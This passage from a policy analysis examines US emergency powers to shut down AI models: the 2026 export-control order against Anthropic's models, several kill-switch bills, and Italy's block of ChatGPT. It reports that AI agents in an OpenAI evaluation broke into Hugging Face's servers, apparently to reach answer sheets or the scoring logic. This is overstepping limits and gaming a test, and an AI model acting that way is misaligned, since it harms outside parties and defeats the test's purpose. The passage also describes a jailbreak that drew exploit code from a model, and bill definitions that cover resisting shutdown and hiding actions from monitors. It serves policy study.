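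Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also brought it up on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

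Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next day. Senior officials met on Friday morning and asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon. A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes. In three calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not unlock the model's hacking abilities in general. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had proof. They urged him to withdraw the model while the two sides fixed the problem. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

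The two sides disagree about how the calls ended. A White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". The person close to Anthropic said the government did not beg, and only gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Both may be partly right. If noon meant noon in Washington, about four hours passed between the first call and the letter, enough time for several requests and then an ultimatum.

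The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence, "until further notice", before it gave any "foreign person" access to either model, in any country. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties.

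American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Officials had asked for this withdrawal on the phone, but the letter did not order it.

### An export control used as a recall

An export control governs who may receive a technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main American system, and it can require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions by privately sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly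 to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, rather than particular buyers as those earlier letters had.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the bureau require a licence if a technology might reach foreign military intelligence. Karen Freifeld of Reuters (2026), who saw the letter, reports that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The other provision allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.

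It is doubtful that either provision covers a chatbot that people use over the internet. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the model weights would probably count as an export. But an ordinary Fable 5 customer sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights never leave the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 the bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

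The government could reasonably reply that access to a model can gradually give the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Some answers might also count as controlled technology themselves if they help someone build hacking tools. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on the question seems to have followed.

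Even if the order was lawful, it worked poorly as a safety recall. A recall takes a faulty product away from everyone, but this order restricted access by citizenship. An American criminal could lawfully have kept access to Fable 5, while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objected to cutting off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence. The order also shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem.

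The restriction on Mythos 5 is harder to explain as a response to the jailbreak. Mythos 5 is a version with fewer safeguards that goes only to selected organisations, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards creates no obvious new danger there. But officials may also have been worried about who those organisations were. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, which the government approved, and later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

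Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the June order to a similar suspicion, though its account rests on a single source. An export control addresses that concern much better than it addresses a jailbreak. But a licence requirement for the suspect organisations would also have addressed it, and the public could have kept access to Fable 5.

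### The return of both models

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House then sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The members asked for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the restriction, and asked whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard. They wanted answers by June 26.

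On June 26 Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It cited "significant progress" and removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of named entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could approve its users by name.

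Fable 5 could not return until Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

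In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to promptly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also committed to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These commitments go well beyond repairing the fault. A judge deciding whether to lift a firearm order early considers whether the danger has passed, not whether the respondent will help the police with future investigations. Anthropic described the commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work, and it may have been glad to make them. But it was bargaining while its two newest products were off the market, a few weeks after it had filed confidentially to go public.

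### Missing parts of the procedure

A petitioner for a firearm order has to swear to specific facts. Lutnick's letter gave a legal conclusion, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, but Anthropic says it included no specific details. The company already knew of the jailbreak from Amazon, but it says the government presented its own evidence only verbally, and it had to infer which report had prompted the order. The legal ground was also hard to rebut, because Anthropic could run tests to show that a jailbreak was minor, but no company can prove that a foreign spy will never use its product.

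Anthropic had some notice, since Amodei spent part of the afternoon arguing with the officials who were about to act. A firearm respondent may learn of an emergency order only when the police arrive. Emergency orders often rest on one side's evidence, so the first night of the Anthropic order was not very different from that of a firearm order. The larger difference is that in most of the states described earlier, a firearm respondent would have had a hearing before a judge within 14 days, while Anthropic had meetings with the department that had restricted it.

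The restriction also had no end date. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the licence requirement was to last until the bureau sent another letter revising or rescinding it. The order lasted a fairly short time only because the department chose to end it. If the talks had failed, Anthropic would have had to obtain a licence or win a lawsuit, and the government would not have had to prove anything again.

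Officials were inconsistent about what would end the restriction. One told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that fixing the jailbreak could be enough. According to other press accounts, the government insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that lifting the restriction might depend on a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Engineers can test whether the first condition has been met, but the second would amount to a permanent ban if those experts are right, and the third depends on how officials feel.

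Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The White House and the National Security Agency were informally involved in Lutnick's decision.

Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government be able to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would create a statutory process.

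### The security case and the replies to it

The best argument for the order comes from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and Amodei had compared the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb. Within days of the public release, Amazon researchers showed that they could get past some of those safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. David Sacks, a White House adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, supported the order and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

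Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had produced nothing special because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

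Anthropic's tests rebut the claim that Amazon had extracted an unusually dangerous result, but they don't completely rule out that someone could use the same technique on a stronger model to get something worse. Officials could not settle that question on a Friday afternoon, so a pause of a few days to investigate seems defensible. The pause becomes harder to defend once the tests are done, particularly since the government has published nothing to contradict them.

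If a narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a shutdown, the government could justify shutting down almost any model, and officials would effectively choose which company to punish. Anthropic said that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases by every leading developer. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, asked whether officials now had a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone reported a vulnerability.

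### The charge of selective treatment

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic since the winter. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "radical left" and "woke". On March 3, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Herrera and Nolan report the government had never before applied to an American business. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in work on Pentagon contracts.

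Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the case was still going on in June. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, apparently referring to this dispute, says a federal judge found that illegal retaliation for speech was likely. This is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, a judge had already found that the same administration had probably punished the same company for its opinions.

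Several facts make the June order look like a continuation of the administration's earlier conflict with Anthropic. The government did not restrict OpenAI's models, even though they could reportedly do similar things and Jassy had expressed concern about the whole industry. Rozenshtein notes reports that it had no plans to restrict comparable models. He also quotes the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order by saying that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. One official complained to Axios that the company had "screwed us". The same article reports that Anthropic further annoyed the administration by enlisting a cybersecurity expert whom officials considered a "radical Democrat", though this should have had no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe.

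Some evidence also counts against the charge. White House officials said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated, and Politico does not name Hegseth among the officials who took part in the calls. Relations had improved since April, when Anthropic began working with security agencies on the release of Mythos. The government had also cleared Fable 5 for launch, which officials who wanted to hurt the company could have refused to do. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, because more organisations were getting access to Mythos.

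The administration also put pressure on OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that in late June the company agreed to the government's request to limit a preview of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that officials had approved. OpenAI received no public order. This fits the officials' claim that they restricted Anthropic because it would not cooperate, but the officials may also have been more willing to negotiate with a company they liked.

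A defender of the order could say that an emergency power has to act on one company at a time. Officials had a report about only Fable 5, and waiting to test every model on the market would have left a possible danger in place. A judge who takes a dangerous man's guns doesn't first check whether his neighbours are just as dangerous. "Is informed" letters often work this way too, and Just Security says they are often precursors to broader public restrictions.

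This is a good defence of the first few days. But a judge in a firearm case applies a standard that the legislature wrote for everyone, and someone worried about the neighbour can bring a petition under the same law. The Commerce Department published no standard for jailbreaks. Anyone who thought GPT-5.5 was equally dangerous had no test to cite and no procedure for asking the department to act. Starting with Anthropic would have been easier to justify if the department had then tested the other leading models and published the results.

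The available evidence does not show that the order was a pretext. The officials probably believed there was a danger, and their history with Anthropic probably made them less patient with Amodei's request for more time. A fair procedure has to guard against mixed motives, because they are much more common than outright malice and much harder to prove.

### The risk of political misuse

The case gives some support to the objection that officials will use emergency powers over AI against companies they dislike. The order let officials shut down a company's main product in an evening without publishing their evidence, and then decide for themselves when it was safe. A company that has seen this happen may, for example, soften its public criticism or agree to a military contract it would otherwise refuse, even if it never receives a letter itself. In his essay, Amodei had asked for protection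 against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The objection also worries people who want more oversight of AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of several attempts to regulate AI, called export control the government's "least answerable instrument". Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

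One reply is that this is an argument for limiting the power, not for denying it altogether. Police can abuse firearm orders too, but they have to persuade a judge. Independent testing would similarly make it harder for officials with a grudge to act if an outside laboratory had found nothing wrong.

Another reply is that refusing to pass an emergency law does not prevent emergency action. The president's executive order of June 2 gave officials no way to stop a release, so when they wanted to stop one, they used a law designed to keep technology away from foreign armies and spies. Congress wrote that law without AI shutdowns in mind, so it included no safeguards for them.

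Still, a new law would leave existing export-control law in place. Officials who lost in court under the new law could immediately send another "is informed" letter, unless Congress also barred them from using export controls to address a model's safety faults.

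## American bills for emergency shutdown powers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic. It is the most detailed of several bills in Congress on stopping a dangerous AI model quickly. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain kinds of incident, and the company could challenge the order in court. But the bill sets no date or condition for an order to end.

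### Companies, models and incidents

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company only if the company offers such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

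The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the company earned nothing from it in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would not cover a model until the calendar year after its release, when the company may already have replaced it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could avoid this by treating a company's models as a single technology. The department could also change the definitions, which the bill requires it to update within 90 days and every year afterward.

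Open-weight models are a larger gap. Congressman Ted Lieu acknowledged in an article posted by his office that the bill as written would not affect them. He called them a difficult problem because a developer cannot fix a model after releasing it onto the internet.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), adds throttling, or slowing a model, to this list. But under the bill's text, the Secretary only has to consider requiring throttling and other milder controls, including cutting a model's computing power, disabling one capability, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

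The bill should make firmer provision for the milder controls, because a company can carry out an order only as narrowly as its equipment allows. A company that had built only an off switch would have to shut a model down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June, even if the order concerned one dangerous capability.

The Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

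- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

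A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets unauthorised access to its own weights.

The sponsors' announcement describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill requires an incident to have already occurred. The Secretary therefore could not act on laboratory tests showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Secretary would have to prove what a system has done, which is usually easier than predicting what a respondent will do, as a judge must in a firearm case.

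Only one of the four types of incident requires anyone to be harmed, so the Secretary could often act on a warning sign. But the other three are broad enough to worry a developer. A coding program that hid a failed test from the software monitoring it might meet the definition of concealment. Large companies probably see minor episodes like this often, and an official with a grudge could look for one. The main protection is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a hidden failed test should not justify a shutdown.

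### How an order would work

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither official could veto the order. The department would not need a judge's approval or have to hear from the company first, and the bill sets no standard of proof for finding that an incident occurred.

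The company would then have to preserve the model weights and telemetry, the technical records of how the system operated. This would keep evidence for investigators and allow the model to be restored later. The company would also have to notify operators and users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or other technical checks.

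The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the department's orders. The Commerce Department had no similar duty when it restricted Anthropic. But the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to publish it. It also exempts the company's nonpublic information from public-records laws, so outsiders might never learn why a model became unavailable.

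A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. This first appeal is weak because it goes back to the official who issued the order, and the deadline to file passes while the company's engineers may still be trying to work out what happened.

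The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order if it filed within 60 days. This right to review by a named court is the bill's best safeguard. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's customers and lawyers could not be sure how far a court would examine an export-control letter.

The company has 60 days to file its challenge, but the bill doesn't require the appeals court to hear or decide the case quickly. The court can suspend the order while it considers the case. Unlike the respondent in a firearm case, a developer that did not file would never get a hearing.

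Violating the law would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine, but not before shutting down a model.

Even the larger fine, which comes to $7.3 billion over a year, may not deter the largest companies. A company that earned more than that in a year from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay for refusing. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could sue for a court order. A company that defied the order would be in contempt of court, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

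The bill also excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for late paperwork, but taken literally, it would also excuse a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency if it repaired the switch within a month.

### An order with no end date

Suppose the Secretary ordered a company to shut down a model on March 1. The company would have until March 3 to petition for reconsideration. If it filed that day, the Secretary would have until March 8 to respond. The company would have until April 30 to go to the appeals court. If its engineers found and repaired the fault on June 1, the deadlines to petition and to appeal would have passed, and the order would still be in force.

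The bill sets no expiry date for the order, no process for renewing it and no test that a repaired model must pass. The company could still ask the Secretary to lift the order, and perhaps sue if the Secretary refused. It could argue that a shutdown is no longer proportionate once the danger has gone. But it would be relying on general administrative law, and a court might rule that the deadline for challenging the order had passed.

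This omission matters most when the evidence is unclear. After a loss of control, engineers may never be sure why a system behaved as it did. The order would continue anyway, like the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The official who issued it would have little reason to lift it, since they could be blamed for a disaster if they lifted it too early, while waiting too long would mostly cost the company money.

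An amendment could fix this fairly easily. The order could expire after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh evidence, and the company could have a right to a retest whenever it claimed to have repaired the fault. Renewal would allow for investigations whose length nobody can predict, which is the argument for leaving the date open, though it would mean some work for the department every two weeks.

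### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

News reports presented the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. AI agents had broken in during a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

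Semafor reports that the agents were looking for the test's answer sheets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and said in August that it thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better test result by means that OpenAI had not intended.

The bill can't have been drafted in response to the break-in, because the House text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. This may explain why the bill fits the event so badly.

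The main difficulty is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI described the break-in as happening during an internal evaluation. If the exclusion applied, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in under this law, and the Secretary could not have ordered the company to do anything.

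The government could reasonably reply that this was no longer red-teaming once the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, and those servers were real systems belonging to another company. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A court could accept either reading, and an official who has to decide within hours would not know whether the order was lawful.

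The bill's definition of a covered company might also have limited an order's reach. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.6 to selected partners by then but had not offered the more capable model to anyone, so an order might have covered only GPT-5.6. Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI could not have earned $500 million in 2025 from a model it first offered in 2026.

If the government overcame all these objections, the break-in would probably count as a loss of control, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. An order would still have come too late to stop the attack, because Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion when OpenAI identified its agents as the source. The bill would then have given OpenAI another 15 days to tell the department. An order could have prevented a repeat, for example by keeping the same models off the internet until OpenAI had fixed its test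 environment.

There is a good reason to exclude testing. Researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them or resisting shutdown, and if a successful experiment could bring an emergency order, companies might run fewer tests or avoid the most revealing ones. But that reason no longer applies when a test harms someone outside it. The bill could exclude a test only while its effects stay within the test environment, and it could also cover models that companies use internally.

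PYMNTS reports that the sponsors also cited the June action against Anthropic to explain the need for this power. The bill would probably not have covered that dispute either, because Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, concealed anything from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would deal better with unreleased models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It is mainly about safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. But it would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting a developer's work on a frontier model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary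 would have to find that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so OpenAI could not have avoided an order just because it had never offered the model to customers. The Secretary could also issue an order based on the risk of future harm, as with a firearm order, without waiting for an incident.

But the break-in might not have met the test of imminent catastrophe, because the agents had broken into only one company, which had stopped them. The Secretary would have needed evidence that something much worse was about to happen, such as signs that the agents could escape again and attack a power grid. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow action on a less serious warning, but it does not cover the model. A law that reliably covered the Hugging Face case would have to combine the FRONTIER Act's scope with the Kill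 Switch Act's lower threshold for harm.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules could give the department some of the evidence it would need. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. Violators could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. A large developer could easily afford this penalty, which is much smaller than the Kill Switch Act's fine for defying an emergency order.

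The power would go to the department that issued the June order, so the earlier worries about selective treatment apply here too. A statutory test would at least give courts a standard for reviewing the Secretary's decision. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is also much harder to prove than the "unacceptable risk" Lutnick described in his letter to Anthropic.

### Senator Kennedy's switch for companies

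Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but he would let the company decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

Anews reports that Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended rule could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused the proposal because he thought another study could delay action. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill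 Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

Paul's objection is partly about drafting. A high spending threshold like the one in Lieu's bill would exclude most medical software. But many programs run on someone else's large model and would stop working if that model were shut down. A hospital using such a program would need a backup even if the law didn't mention hospitals. Lieu's bill directs the department to consider this problem, including the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but does not require anyone to have a backup ready before a shutdown.

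Leaving the shutdown switch with the company protects the company from a vindictive official, and the company knows its own systems best. But it loses money whenever it uses the switch. Kennedy's bill would have left the decision in the June dispute with Anthropic, which had not agreed to withdraw its model.

It would have added little at Hugging Face either. OpenAI could stop its agents, but for several days it did not know that they were the attackers. A switch helps only if someone notices the danger in time. It must also work against a model that resists, and Kennedy's and Lieu's bills do not solve that technical problem by requiring companies to have a switch.

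### A review before release

The American AI Security Act would restrict a model before anyone had shown it to be dangerous. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. MeriTalk reports that developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before releasing a model or a substantially modified version of it. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

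The review would take up to 30 days. The government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

This is the opposite of the rule in the AI Kill Switch Act, where a model stays switched off if an official fails to answer a petition. The difference is partly justified, since the Kill Switch Act deals with a model that has already caused an incident, while Gottheimer's bill deals with one that may be harmless. Gottheimer's approach gives the agency a reason to finish on time, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. The 60-day limit could also fail to prevent long delays. If a developer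 thought a recommendation was impossible to follow or unnecessary and had no way to contest it, the model could wait indefinitely.

The bill would go well beyond President Trump's executive order of June 2. That order creates no mandatory licensing and only sets up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Gottheimer argues that voluntary tests are not enough and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

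A review before release could not replace an emergency power. Government tests of Fable 5 before its launch did not prevent the jailbreak that followed. Outsiders will keep finding faults that official testers missed, because outsiders are far more numerous and have more time. The review would also do little about an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing a model internally.

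Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much broader restriction, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause the development of advanced AI systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

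The pause is temporary in principle, but a developer could do nothing to end it, however safe its models were. Ending it would depend on the government hiring people and writing rules. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted to end it might rush the rules.

### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber as of early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that the AI Kill Switch Act, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to PolicyRisk, the bill had at least 11 cosponsors by early October, including the Republicans Moran and Anna Paulina Luna. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, and he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on January 3. If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce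 it.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. A dispute over state laws may delay the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections than the federal law, but the revised text had not appeared by November 26. Lieu says he would reject any bill that prevents states from going further.

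Gottheimer's bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the Sanders and Casar bills are also in committee. Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, but Kennedy could still seek an ordinary vote on it. The day before the block, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance.

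Democrats won majorities in Congress in November, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Trump has opposed mandatory licensing, but his administration shut down two models in June without a licensing system. He may therefore be more willing to accept an emergency power than permanent licensing.

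## Temporary blocks by regulators in Europe and Asia

Regulators in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia have each blocked a chatbot for a few weeks, without asking a court first, and then let it return. Italy used data protection law against ChatGPT in 2023, and Indonesia and Malaysia used their online content rules against Grok in January 2026. The European Union has since gained powers over AI models and products themselves, but has had little time to use them.

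### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets national authorities temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's use of personal data. ChatGPT had suffered a data breach ten days earlier. According to Mondaq, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not clearly told people how it used their data for training and had no adequate legal basis for using the data.

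The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and that the company had 20 days to respond. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI could tell which users the order affected, and ChatGPT stayed available everywhere else.

The Garante's president issued the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases, and the authority's four-member panel ratified it on April 8. By then the panel had met OpenAI's top managers by video, and the company had asked in writing for the restriction to end. OpenAI got a hearing within a week, sooner than many respondents in firearm cases do, but from the same authority that had restricted it.

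The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30 to get the restriction suspended:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, addressed also to people who had never used ChatGPT
- give people in Italy a way to object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties
- give them a way to correct false information about themselves, or to have the data deleted if correction was technically impossible
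- show the notice to new users before they signed up and to existing users when they returned
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or its "legitimate interest" instead
- let users object to training on their own conversations, if it chose legitimate interest
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

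The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15. It also had to submit a plan by May 31 for verifying users' ages and start carrying it out by September 30.

One strength of these release conditions was that anyone could check whether a notice or a form existed. OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do to have the restriction lifted. The Garante also allowed for the technology's limits by accepting deletion where OpenAI could not correct an error. Hunt's conditions for letting ChatGPT back into Hawaii lacked this precision.

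But the conditions left the most serious allegation mostly unresolved. If OpenAI had trained its models on people's data unlawfully, a new notice and an objection form would not undo that. The Garante kept its inquiry open to deal with the question later and reserved the right to issue another urgent order if OpenAI's changes fell short. This approach seems reasonable, because a temporary restriction can get the fixes that are possible within a month while the slower inquiry determines whether the developer broke the law.

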